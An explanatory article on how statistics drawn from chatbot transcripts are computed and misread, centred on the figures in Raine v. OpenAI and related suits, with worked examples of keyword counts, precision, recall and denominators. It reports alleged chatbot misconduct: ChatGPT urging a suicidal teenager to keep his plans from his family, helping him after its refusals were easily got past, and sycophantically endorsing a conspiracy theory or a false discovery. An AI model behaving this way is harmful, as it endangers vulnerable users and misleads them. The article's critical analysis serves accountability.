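# Transcript statistics as evidence of chatbot harm: how to compute them, read them and judge them

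## What transcript statistics are and where they are used

A transcript statistic is a number calculated from a transcript, the written record of a person's exchanges with a chatbot. Examples are how often the chatbot used a certain word and what share of its replies gave the number of a crisis line. The transcript covers everything the user and the chatbot wrote to each other, usually over many conversations and sometimes over years. Since 2025, transcript statistics have appeared in lawsuits over suicides, testimony to the US Senate, newspapers, and campaign groups' audits of chatbots. Chatbot companies also produce them, sometimes to describe their users in bulk and sometimes to defend themselves in court.

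Transcript statistics are appealing because a heavy user's transcript can run to thousands of conversations, more than any juror or newspaper reader will get through, and a count can stand in for reading them. But somebody chose what to count, which months to cover and which copy of the record to use, and readers can't see those choices from the number alone.

### What a transcript holds

The smallest unit is the message, a single piece of text from the user or the chatbot. A user's message and the reply to it make a turn, and a continuous thread of messages makes a conversation. Writers often use these words interchangeably, which causes confusion. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son died by suicide, allege that his use of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, rose from a few dozen "chats" a day to more than 300. Elsewhere they put the figure at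 over 650 messages a day. A "chat" here is probably a turn, since 300 turns of two messages each come to 600 messages, and 300 separate conversations a day would be extraordinary.

Each message normally carries its sender's name and the time it was sent. The Raines' lawyers used timestamps to show that sessions often ran past 2 a.m. and that use averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. The daily average depends on a judgement, because a timestamp records only when a message was sent, and whoever adds up the hours has to decide how long a silence ends a session. *Chatbots under lens*, a reposted news item about a later Washington Post analysis of the same account, gives five hours a day for the same month. Different rules about silences could alone explain the gap.

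Replies may also be labelled with the version of the model that wrote them. These labels can help show when a company changed its chatbot partway through someone's history, but the version name doesn't always change with the chatbot. The Raines' lawyers emphasized revised instructions about suicide and self-harm that OpenAI issued on 12 February 2025. A transcript that labelled every reply "GPT-4o", the model the Raines' son used, would not show that revision.

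Moderation scores are another transcript statistic. OpenAI runs a classifier, a program that scores messages for defined kinds of content such as self-harm. The score expresses the program's confidence that the content is present, not how much danger the writer is in. Users who download their own history generally get the messages without the scores, so a family that sues starts with a less complete record than the one on the company's servers.

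### What a transcript may lack

Users delete conversations, and ChatGPT also offers temporary chats, which never enter the user's history. The copy that a family finds may therefore be incomplete, and the missing conversations are unlikely to be random, since people tend to hide what they would least like others to read.

Edited messages and regenerated replies can also change a statistic, and their effect is harder to notice. A user who dislikes an answer can ask for another or reword the message that prompted it. Some copies of a transcript keep the discarded versions, and others keep only the final thread. Suppose a user words a request four ways, and the chatbot refuses the first three and complies with the fourth. The refusal rate is zero if the copy keeps only the final thread and three out of four if it keeps every version. Both rates are correct, so a reader needs to know which copy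 the analyst used.

Any statistic computed from words leaves out images, such as the photographs the Raines' son uploaded, which the family's lawyers treat as some of the most important evidence in the case. Moderation software can also fail to flag them. According to the complaint, the last photograph he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk.

GPT-4o's memory feature could save details from one conversation and use them in later ones. According to the complaint, the feature was on by default, and the lawyers allege that it had stored the boy's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". An analyst who judges a reply from a single conversation may therefore be seeing only part of the input that produced it.

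The largest gap in a transcript is the user's life away from the screen. The New York Times article that first told the Raines' story, kept in the AI Incident Database (a public archive of reported AI failures), mentions an illness and a move to online schooling in the months before the boy's death. A transcript includes such things only if the user writes about them. Families may also not know what a transcript contains. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old whose mother knew about her anxiety and poor sleep. Rottenberg told the chatbot a good deal more, which her family did not know while she was alive.

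### The main families of statistics

The simplest transcript statistic is the keyword count, the number of times a chosen word occurs, regardless of what the speaker means by it. For example, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in his son's exchanges with ChatGPT over three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). That count doesn't separate the son's uses from ChatGPT's.

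A ratio between speakers divides one party's count by the other's. The best-known example, from the Raine case, compares 1,275 mentions of suicide by the chatbot with 213 by the user, or about six to one. Another is the word ratio, which divides the chatbot's total words by the user's. It is the first thing to check when reading a figure like six to one, because chatbots usually write much more than their users, and whoever writes more will use most words more often.

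Labelled shares are meant to measure what messages mean. Researchers define a code, a behaviour such as "discourages self-harm", and report the proportion of messages that show it. People, a classifier or another language model may label each message as showing the behaviour or not. In an August 2025 audit, for example, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable teenagers and classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous, according to the Associated Press account that PBS carried as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

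OpenAI's best-known figure about its own users is also a labelled share, but of people instead of messages. The company estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts weekly users at more than 900 million, and 0.15% of 900 million is 1.35 million people. The Raines' lawyers use a third unit when they allege that 67% of the son's conversations touched on mental health. Shares of responses, users and conversations can't be compared directly, even when they concern the same subject. For example, someone who mentions suicide once counts as much in a share of users as someone who mentions it every night for months, but far less in a share of messages.

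Totals of use (hours, messages, days with any activity) measure the amount of contact but not its content. Trajectory measures take the order of events into account. Shuffling the messages in a transcript would destroy a trend or a date of onset but leave every keyword count and share unchanged. The Raines' lawyers also offer a trajectory measure, alleging that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.

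### The figures in Raine v. OpenAI

Most of these families appear in one case. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and over the following months he wrote to it about anxiety and then about suicide. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025.

Three sets of figures from his transcript are public. His parents' lawyers gave the first in one paragraph of the complaint. OpenAI's lawyers gave the second in the company's formal answer, filed on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes from that answer. The Washington Post published the third on 27 December 2025, in an article that Currier (2025) excerpts on a blog about ethics.

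| Figure | What it counts | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| 213 | Mentions of suicide by Adam, September 2024 to April 2025 | The parents' lawyers |
| 1,275 | Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, same period | The parents' lawyers |
| 377 | Messages flagged for self-harm content; 181 scored over 50% and 23 over 90% | The parents' lawyers, citing OpenAI's moderation software |
| 74 | Warnings that pointed to a suicide hotline, December to April | The Washington Post, with material from the parents' lawyers |
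| 243 | Mentions of "hanging" by ChatGPT, December to April | The Washington Post, with material from the parents' lawyers |
| Up to 20 to 1 | ChatGPT's use of words like "suicide" or "hanging" against Adam's, final weeks | The Washington Post, with material from the parents' lawyers |
| More than 100 | Times ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" | OpenAI's lawyers |

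The 377 flags need the most care. Only 181 of the flagged messages scored above 50%, so the threshold for a flag must be below 50%. The other 196, over half the total, scored 50% or lower. It is also unclear who scored the messages and when. OpenAI may have stored the scores at the time, which would fit the lawyers' statement that its systems documented the boy's decline "in real-time". Or the lawyers may have generated them months later through the Moderation API, a public service that lets anyone who holds the messages score them with OpenAI's moderation classifier. The family found the conversations by searching the boy's devices, and a complaint is filed before the defendant hands over its internal records. The lawyers also cite the Moderation API by name when they give the score for the final photograph.

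The complaint also uses units inconsistently. It gives a count of 17, for a term related to the method, as "references" in one paragraph and as "conversations" in the next.

The numbers lost their attribution as they were repeated. The day after the filing, Fortune (2025) reported that Adam "mentioned suicide 213 times" and the chatbot 1,275 times, without adding "allegedly" to either count. Three weeks later his father, Matthew Raine (2025), gave the Senate Judiciary Committee the 1,275 figure and the six-to-one ratio. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reported that OpenAI's monitoring system had "flagged" more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam. The complaint uses "flagged" for the 377 messages but "tracked" for the 213 mentions. The difference matters because "flagged" implies that the software picked the message out as a warning sign.

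It is less clear who produced the Post's figures. In the passage Currier quotes, the reporters say the family's attorneys "shared analysis of Adam's account", but Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that the attorneys shared the account data itself. The difference matters because reporters with the messages could have done their own counting, while reporters with only an analysis would have charted someone else's. The Post's own wording deserves more trust here, and it suggests the attorneys shared an analysis. Storyboard18, which supplies the December-to-April dates, attributes the 74 and the 243 to the lawsuit, but neither number is in the paragraph where the lawyers list their counts. That paragraph lists 42 "discussions" of hanging, a different unit that can't confirm or contradict 243 mentions of the word. The 20-to-1 ratio has the weakest support, since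 it comes secondhand through *Chatbots under lens*. It is also a maximum, and "up to" 20 times in some stretch of the final weeks is compatible with a much lower ratio over the whole period.

OpenAI's "more than 100" and the Post's 74 could both be accurate, because they count different things. The Post counted hotline warnings. OpenAI's lawyers counted "crisis resources and trusted individuals", which would include a reply that suggested talking to a relative. They may also have counted over a longer period. This distinction is also lost in retelling. *Chatbots under lens* reports OpenAI as saying that the chatbot directed Adam to the 988 lifeline, the US crisis number, over 100 times. Both sides agree that the chatbot often gave such advice. Adam's father told the New York Times that he saw messages of that sort "again and again" in the chat.

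In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the parents had used "selective portions" of the chats, and it submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. In December it added that the family wanted only a select portion to stay sealed and that it would follow the court's decision. The full conversations were still not public at the end of 2025, according to the Post, so readers could not check the totals that each side published. OpenAI's objection about selectivity applies equally to a bare "more than 100" and to the excerpts in the parents' complaint.

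### Where the litigation stands

Bloomberg Law described the Raines' case as the first of its kind against OpenAI. By 1 December 2026 there were many more, and a California court had coordinated the mental-health cases into a single proceeding before Judge Ethan Schulman. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 suits in that proceeding. Most include claims of strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. It is still undecided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law and its stricter standards. The families reply that the company's design choices are defects in a product.

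State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was first, with the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) of 1 June. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Their eight complaints share the same counsel but went to separate courts, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in them. The main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, while its products encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Similar claims will now go forward in nine state courts. Four more private suits, including the Habib family's, also reached the San Francisco court on 14 October.

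No court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a user's death so far. The closest plaintiffs came to winning in the early cases was a ruling against Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot companions. The judge let most of a family's claims go forward and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. The ruling gave the family the chance to prove its case, but it did not find that the company caused anything. So there is no verdict yet that shows how much weight a jury will give to a number like 1,275.

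### Conduct, knowledge and cause

People cite transcript statistics as evidence for three different claims, about what the chatbot did, what the company knew, and what caused an injury. They often slide from one claim to another within a paragraph.

The 1,275 mentions, the 74 hotline warnings and OpenAI's "more than 100" are all counts of what the chatbot did. Anyone with the complete transcript can check them, provided everyone agrees on what counts as a mention or a warning.

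The complaint uses the 377 flags as evidence of what OpenAI knew, so the date of the scoring matters as much as the total. If OpenAI's software scored a message the night it was sent and the company stored the score, that is evidence that the company had a warning available. The same score obtained by a lawyer the following summer shows only that the software was capable of giving a warning. Even a score from the time does not show whether any employee saw it or whether OpenAI had set up its systems to act on it.

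Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. A transcript can't show what would have happened to the same person with a different chatbot, or with none, and courts have their own rules about what other evidence can address that question. Both sides in the Raine case still claim that the transcript shows what caused the son's death. The parents' lawyers call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". OpenAI's lawyers answer that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause it, and they point to his statements that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the product. The states' suits depend less on proving cause. An attorney general who accuses OpenAI of overstating its product's safety can rely largely on evidence of what the chatbot did and what the company knew when it made its promises, whereas the Raines also have to connect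 those things to their son's death.

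## Counting words and what the count leaves out

A person has to write the rules for a keyword count, even though the count looks more objective than other transcript statistics because a computer produces the same total every time. Published counts seldom include these rules. For example, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the paragraph of the Raines' complaint that contains the figure 1,275. That paragraph does not define a "mention" or explain how it differs from a "discussion" or a "reference".

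### Writing the rules

A chatbot might reply, "I'm sorry the suicidal thoughts are back. You can call or text 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. You don't have to be planning suicide to use it." A search for the exact word "suicide" finds two occurrences, or one if the search is case-sensitive. A search for the stem "suicid", which also catches "suicidal", finds three. Counting messages that contain the word, instead of occurrences, gives one under any of these rules. So the same reply can add one, two or three to the total.

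A longer word list will catch more relevant passages but also more irrelevant ones. Adding "die" brings in phones that are about to die and people who could die of embarrassment. If the software searches for the letters instead of the whole word, it also counts "diet", "soldier" and "studied", which can inflate the total for a teenager who used the chatbot for history homework.

The analyst also has to decide whose words to count. Separating the user's words from the chatbot's is easy, but a user may paste in an essay or a news article, and its keywords then count as the user's own. Whether the analyst counts occurrences or messages probably matters most for a total like 1,275, which could come from quite different transcripts, one with 1,275 replies that each contain one mention or one with 300 replies that each contain four or five.

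### Words that shouldn't count

Even with the rules settled, a count takes in many uses of a word that have nothing to do with harm. All of these invented replies would add to a chatbot's total for "suicide":

- "Call 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline." (the name of a hotline)
- "I can't help with anything to do with suicide." (a refusal)
- "You wrote that the word 'suicide' frightens you." (a quotation of the user)
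- "Juliet's suicide ends the feud." (fiction)
- "Feeling this low doesn't make you suicidal." (negation, if the search includes "suicidal")
- "The runner on third scores on a suicide squeeze." (another sense, from baseball)

"Hanging" has more meanings unrelated to self-harm than "suicide" does. People hang out and hang pictures, and a student who asks how to format a bibliography will read about hanging indents.

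Hotline names probably explain only a small part of the 1,275. If every one of the Post's 74 hotline warnings included the line's full name once, that would account for about 6% of the total, and if every one included it twice, about 12%. Refusals, quotations and careful questions about how the boy was feeling could explain much more, but nobody can estimate their share without reading the messages.

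People who repeat the figure tend to treat it as sufficient evidence of wrongdoing. In the newsletter post *Objection*, Manhattan public defender Eliza Orlins argues that a company can't excuse a product that "mentions suicide 1,275 times to a teenager who later dies". A chatbot that had urged the boy 1,275 times to call the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline would also fit that description. Orlins also quotes excerpts from the chatbot's replies, which are far better evidence than the number.

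### Danger without the keyword

A count also misses relevant messages, and these errors are harder to notice because there is no match to check. NPR's *Saving Lives Via Text Message* (2017) describes a volunteer at Crisis Text Line, a US charity that counsels people by text message. When a man wrote, "I just want to disappear," her training had taught her to take notice. She asked whether he was thinking of suicide, and he was in immediate danger. An analyst would be unlikely to put any of the words in his sentence on a list of words to count.

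A chatbot's reply to a photograph may be harmful and still add nothing to the count. If a user uploads a picture and asks "Is this enough?", the chatbot can give lethal help by answering "Yes, that should be enough." Encouragement can also use ordinary words. When the Raines' son wrote that he wanted his family to find out and stop him, ChatGPT advised him against letting them see the evidence. According to court records that Tuquero (2025) quotes for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, it added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." This is one of the most troubling sentences made public from the transcript, but a count of "suicide" or "hanging" would miss it because it contains neither word.

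Crisis Text Line ran into both kinds of error with a word list it used to move the people in most danger to the front of the queue. When the service launched in 2013, its staff chose 50 words, mostly by instinct, including "die", "cut" and "suicide". Software flagged any conversation whose opening messages contained one of them. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that the list flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed people who described what they were about to do in ordinary words.

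The charity then looked for warning words in its past conversations instead of guessing them. It took conversations that its counselors had afterwards marked as high-risk and measured which words and phrases appeared in the opening messages more often than chance would predict. On a test set of more than 45,000 new conversations, the new method cut false alarms by 52% and the miss rate by 13%. The smaller gain on misses suggests they are harder to fix. Business Insider's *The unexpected red-flag words and emojis suicide counselors look for* lists "vampire" and "11:11" among the signals found later, which few people would have guessed.

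The best-known result of this work concerns the word "ibuprofen". In *To* (Wollner, 2017), a profile for Brown University's alumni magazine, the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, says that counselors are 16 times more likely to end up calling 911 when texters name a common painkiller than when they write "suicide". Later that year NPR repeated the figure but gave the outcome as a suicide attempt within the next 24 hours. Lublin's version is safer because a charity can count its own emergency calls but will often not learn what a texter did afterwards. A press release by Crisis Text Line (2020) also gives the outcome as a 911 call.

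The size of the effect is less certain. The Living Library's *This emoji could mean your suicide risk is high, according to AI* summarizes a later analysis of 129 million messages from 2013 to 2019. There, the names of several medicines were only two to three times as likely as "suicide" to lead to an emergency rescue, and the strongest signal the article mentions, the pill emoji, was 4.4 times as likely. It's unclear why the multiple shrank, though the later list may not cover the same words. The later analysis supports the direction of the finding, but 16 is best treated as an early figure.

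"Predicted" may also be too strong a word. One of the charity's examples is a message from someone who had already taken an overdose, so the name of the medicine was a sign of an existing emergency rather than a future one. The finding also wouldn't carry over to ChatGPT, because people who contact a crisis line are already in distress, whereas most people who ask a chatbot about ibuprofen presumably have a headache.

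### Precision and recall on ten replies

Precision and recall are standard measures of these errors. In the ten invented replies below, chatbots A and B each respond to the same five situations, and the keyword is any form of "suicide".

| Chatbot | Situation | Reply | Mentions | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | User hints at wanting to die | "Are you thinking about suicide? You can tell me." | 1 | No |
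| A | User admits to it | "Please call 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, now." | 1 | No |
| A | User asks whether a plan would work | "I won't help with suicide. Who is at home with you?" | 1 | No |
| A | User wants nobody to know | "Suicidal thoughts are a lot to carry alone. Who could you tell?" | 1 | No |
| A | User needs help with an essay | "Juliet's suicide ends the feud." | 1 | No |
| B | User hints at wanting to die | "Maybe you've done enough." | 0 | Yes |
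| B | User admits to it | "After the year you've had, suicide makes sense." | 1 | Yes |
| B | User asks whether a plan would work | "Yes, that would be enough." | 0 | Yes |
| B | User wants nobody to know | "Then let's keep it between us." | 0 | Yes |
| B | User needs help with an essay | "The two families make peace." | 0 | No |

Chatbot A mentions suicide five times and does nothing wrong, while Chatbot B mentions it once and gives four harmful replies out of five. Someone who based a headline on the count would wrongly blame Chatbot A.

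Precision is the share of flagged messages that show the behavior. The keyword flags six replies, and only one of them is harmful, so its precision is 1/6, or 17%. Recall is the share of messages with the behavior that are flagged. Four replies are harmful and the keyword flags one of them, so its recall is 1/4, or 25%. Picking replies at random would give higher precision on average, 40%, because four of the ten replies are harmful.

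The keyword performs much better if the analyst instead wants replies that concern the user's own risk of suicide, whether the reply is good or bad. Eight of the ten replies do, and the keyword catches five of them, with the line about Juliet as its only false alarm. Precision is now 5/6, or 83%, and recall is 5/8, or 63%. The keyword detects the subject fairly well but misconduct poorly, and keywords in real transcripts can be expected to perform roughly the same way. Writers make a mistake when they report a count of replies on the subject as a count of misconduct.

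On a real transcript, the analyst can estimate precision by reading a random sample of the flagged messages. Estimating recall also requires a random sample of the unflagged messages, because those contain the misses. Suppose a keyword flags 500 messages and leaves 10,000 unflagged. The analyst reads 100 of the flagged messages and finds 30 harmful, which implies about 150 harmful messages among the 500. The analyst then reads 200 of the unflagged messages and finds two harmful, which implies about 100 among the 10,000. Recall is therefore about 150 out of 250, or 60%. But this estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only two misses. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of missed messages runs from about 12 to about 360, so the true recall could be anywhere from roughly 30% to over 90%, even before allowing for error in the 150.

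Either measure can mislead when reported alone. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* reports that a later model, built from neural networks, identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk in their first conversations. That figure is the model's recall, and a system that flagged everybody would score 100%. To judge the model, readers also need to know how many of the people it flagged were not at such risk.

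### 74 warnings, 243 mentions and "more than 100 times"

A Washington Post headline paired two of the paper's figures from the Raine transcript, 74 suicide warnings and 243 mentions of "hanging". Free Press Journal joined them with a "but", as if the second outweighed the first. A count of warnings, which are something the chatbot did, isn't comparable with a count of a word it used.

A reply can add to both totals. "You've brought up hanging again, and I'm worried. Please call 988" counts as one warning and one mention. A refusal that uses the word "hanging" three times adds three mentions and no warning. A harmful reply that uses "it" instead of the word adds nothing to either. Dividing 243 by 74 gives 3.3 mentions per warning, but a higher or lower ratio would not be better or worse.

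A fair comparison would count the replies that warned him and the replies that helped or encouraged him over the same months, and report separately the replies that did both. None of the published figures from the transcript makes this comparison. The count of 243 does suggest that the subject came up repeatedly over four months, and it points to the passages that somebody should read.

In the filing that Claims Journal quotes, OpenAI's lawyers count "more than 100" referrals to help. Referrals are a better unit than words because directing someone to help is an act. But the figure does not show when the referrals came. A hundred spread over the whole period would mean something different from a hundred in the winter and hardly any in his last weeks.

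The count also leaves out the rest of each reply. A reply such as "Please talk to someone you trust. As for your question, yes, that would be enough" contains a referral, so OpenAI could include it in its total while the family's lawyers cited it as one of the worst in the transcript. Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025) reports the parents' allegation that ChatGPT at first resisted some of the conversations and insisted that their son seek help, but that he could easily get past this. If they are right, some of the hundred referrals came shortly before the help that they blame for his death.

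Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's online safety, told Tuquero that naming a hotline while carrying on the conversation "doesn't interrupt harmful engagement and overdependence". This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement, but it describes a problem that OpenAI's figure would have to rule out. The company could address much of this concern by publishing the date of each referral and the number of replies that gave a referral and then complied with the request anyway. Readers would still want to know how many of the boy's messages warranted a referral.

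### Ten times as many yeses

In November 2025 the Washington Post published a much larger keyword count. The Post found that ChatGPT had begun its replies with "yes", "correct" or something similar nearly 17,500 times, almost ten times as often as with "no" or "wrong". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Has Problems Saying No* took this as evidence of "major sycophancy problems". Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them.

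The Post's reporters started with 93,268 conversations from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves web pages, and kept the 47,000 that were mainly in English and dated from June 2024 or later. According to Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data*, the collection runs to August 2025, and all of it was public because users had made links to share their chats. Most conversations never get a link. People share the ones that impressed, amused or alarmed them, and Gizmodo acknowledges that this may have shaped the results. The Post had people sort a random sample of 500 chats by topic, with a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points. That margin covers the random error from sampling 500 chats out of 47,000, but not the difference between shared chats and private ones, which could be much larger.

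The ratio also doesn't show how common either opening was. Nearly 17,500 replies opened with a yes and a tenth as many with a no, which makes about 19,000 in total. The collection has 47,000 conversations, each with at least one reply, so at most about 41% of replies opened either way, and the comparison leaves out the rest. Many conversations have several replies, so the real share is probably well below 41%.

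The deeper problem is that agreement is sycophantic only when the user was wrong or needed to hear something else. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and "Should I see a doctor about this chest pain?" both deserve a yes, and a yes to "Can you put this in a table?" is not an opinion. If users who ask a chatbot to confirm something are right ten times out of eleven, a perfectly honest chatbot will say yes ten times as often as no. A "no" can also be sycophantic, as when a user who was being unreasonable asks "Was I being unreasonable?" and the chatbot replies "No, not at all."

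The Post's reporters found replies that look sycophantic. One user suggested that the film *Monsters, Inc.* was connected to a plan by Google's parent company for global domination, and ChatGPT laid out the conspiracy. But that reply, as Gizmodo quotes it, begins "Let's line up the pieces", so a search for "yes" would have missed it. To measure sycophancy, someone would have to draw a random sample of the replies, decide in each case whether the user was right, and report how often ChatGPT agreed with the users who were wrong.

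### What keyword counts are good for

Keyword counts are still useful. They take very little work, even on a transcript of many thousands of messages. Two people with the same transcript and the same rules will get the same total, so an opponent can check the figure and, if the rules are bad, show what better ones would give. To allow such checks, whoever publishes a count has to include the word list and word forms, give each speaker's total separately, and report how many messages contain the words as well as how often the words occur. Repeating the count without the hotline's name takes a minute and answers an obvious objection.

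Word counts are most useful for finding passages to read. A program can print every occurrence of "hanging" with the sentences on either side, and someone could read 243 of these passages in an afternoon and separate the warnings from the help. Because a keyword search misses so much, the reader should also check a random selection of messages that don't contain the word, and the replies to any images.

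How much error is tolerable depends on how the word list is used. When Crisis Text Line's first list raised a false alarm, someone who was not in immediate danger moved up a queue, a small drawback given that the list helped reach others sooner. A false match in a published total adds to the evidence for an accusation that a product helped to kill someone, or for a company's claim that it tried to save them. A list accurate enough to sort a queue may therefore be far too inaccurate for a complaint or a headline.

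## Adjusting for the length of a conversation

ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times to the Raines' son's 213, and what this six-to-one ratio means depends on how much more ChatGPT wrote overall.

### The length correction

An analyst can correct for length by dividing each speaker's count by the number of words that speaker wrote. The result is a rate, usually given per 1,000 words. Dividing one rate by the other compares the two speakers, and the terms can be rearranged:

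ratio of rates = (chatbot's count ÷ chatbot's words) ÷ (user's count ÷ user's words)

ratio of rates = (chatbot's count ÷ user's count) ÷ (chatbot's words ÷ user's words)

The last bracket is the word ratio, so the ratio of rates is the ratio of counts divided by the word ratio. A reader who has the two counts needs only the word ratio to calculate the ratio of rates.

In the Raine case, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and the boy 213 times, a ratio of 5.99. If ChatGPT wrote three times as many words as he did, it mentioned suicide about twice as often per word. If it wrote six times as many, the two rates were about equal. If it wrote twelve times as many, he mentioned suicide about twice as often per word as ChatGPT did.

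The word ratio does not appear to be public. The *First Amended Complaint* gives no word totals in its account of the facts, and OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal. Tuquero reports that ChatGPT once answered the boy with 384 words. His message, as PolitiFact quotes it, has 32 words, so the ratio for that exchange is 12. This is only an illustration, because journalists pick out striking replies and the quotation may not include the whole message.

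ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that he had discovered a world-changing formula. Their transcript gives a rough lower bound on the word ratio. Nolan (2025) puts the conversation at more than a million words over 300 hours, or about 56 words a minute, but doesn't divide the total between the speakers. If Brooks had typed 20 words a minute for all 300 hours without stopping to read, he would have written 360,000 words, leaving at least 640,000 for ChatGPT, a word ratio of about 1.8. He must have spent much of the time reading, so the real ratio was probably far higher, unless he pasted in a lot of text.

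The six-to-one figure is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT dwelt on suicide more than the boy did, because a chatbot that used the word at the same rate as he did but wrote six times as much would produce the same figure.

A corrected ratio below one wouldn't show that ChatGPT was blameless either. Someone who writes "I keep thinking about suicide" has used the keyword once in five words, a rate of 20%. A reply that uses it six times in 200 words has a rate of only 3%, yet most readers would say it dwells on the subject. An analyst who wants to learn who kept bringing up suicide would do better to record who mentioned it first in each conversation, because that depends much less on length.

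### Why dividing by messages doesn't help

Dividing by the number of messages, another possible correction for length, hardly changes a comparison between the user and the chatbot. ChatGPT normally answers each message once, so the two sides send nearly equal numbers of messages however long the replies are. At the alleged peak in the Raine case, the boy sent over 300 messages in a day and the two sides together sent more than 650, which fits a ratio of about one to one. If one side makes six times as many mentions in total, it therefore also makes about six times as many per message.

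Analysts can also count the messages that contain a word at least once. This stops a single repetitive reply from adding ten to the total, but long messages still have more chances to include the word. If each word has a probability p of being the keyword, independently of the others, a message of n words contains it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.001, or one word in a thousand, a 30-word message has about a 3% chance of containing the keyword and a 384-word reply has about a 32% chance. A chart of flagged messages would show the chatbot raising the subject more than ten times as often as the user, even though both use the word at the same rate.

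The gap is usually smaller than the formula predicts because words in real text aren't independent. A reply that uses "suicide" once is likely to use it again, so its mentions are concentrated in fewer replies. The analyst can remove most of the remaining gap by comparing messages of similar length, or by splitting both sides' text into 50-word blocks and flagging blocks instead of messages.

Shares of conversations have the same problem. If every message has a 1% chance of touching on mental health, a thread of ten messages has about a 10% chance of mentioning it and a thread of 200 has an 87% chance. A user who keeps everything in a few long threads will have a higher share of "mental health conversations" than one who starts a new thread for each question, even if both write the same messages.

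### Choosing a denominator

The right denominator depends on what the writer wants to know.

| Divide by | Question the rate answers | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | How much of the text concerns the subject? | Padding in long replies lowers the rate |
| Messages | How often does a message do this? | Long messages have more chances to do it |
| Conversations | How many threads touch on it at all? | A thread may last two minutes or two months |
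| Users | How many people does it affect? | One message counts as much as a thousand |
| Days | How often did it happen in this person's life? | The start date changes the average |
| Hours | How concentrated was it while the person was using the chatbot? | The total depends on how long a silence ends a session |

OpenAI's estimates from October 2025 show how much the share of users affected can differ from the share of messages. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes the company as finding possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania in 0.07% of the users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. The first share is seven times the second, though both describe the same people. A single message with such signs adds a user to the 0.07%, but every unrelated message that user sends that week lowers the share of messages.

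The two percentages are easier to connect as totals. Tuquero calculated that 0.07% of about 800 million weekly users is 560,000 people. The daily volume in the title of United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* implies about 17.5 billion messages a week, or 22 per user. If 0.01% of those messages are affected, that is 1.75 million a week, or an average of about three per affected person. This estimate is rough because 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%, which would put the average between about 1.6 and 4.7. The average would also double if OpenAI's percentage covers ChatGPT's replies and the 2.5 billion does not.

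The share of users is the better figure for estimating how many people may need help. The share of messages is useful for planning, such as estimating how much text reviewers would have to read. A company that reported only the share of messages, 0.01%, would make the problem look much smaller than it is.

The share of users who show these signs also depends on the length of the period measured. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% would stay about the same over a month if the same people showed the signs every week, but would approach 0.28% if different people did. Counting everyone who uses ChatGPT at some point in the month, a larger group than the users in any one week, would lower the monthly share. OpenAI's weekly figure therefore isn't comparable to a survey that asks about the past year.

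A daily average depends on the start date. The Atlanta station WSB-TV reported that the Raines' son received responses about suicide more than eight times a day on average between late fall and his death. Dividing 1,275 by eight gives 159 days, so the average must start in early November. The lawyers' count starts in September, and over those roughly seven months the average is below six. Either start is defensible, since he seems not to have raised the subject with ChatGPT until late in the fall. The station also treated the 1,275 mentions as separate responses, although a single response can contain several mentions. A daily average also hides variation, and the transcript may have had weeks with few mentions and nights with dozens.

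### Did the flags rise faster than the hours?

The Raines' lawyers allege that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025, a roughly seven- to tenfold increase. The Center for Humane Technology's *Key Takeaways* gives the increase as "10x", the top of that range. The Center, a nonprofit and expert consultant on the case, separately notes that the boy's ChatGPT use grew to four hours a day by March 2025. The two figures need to be read together, because heavier use would by itself raise the number of flags.

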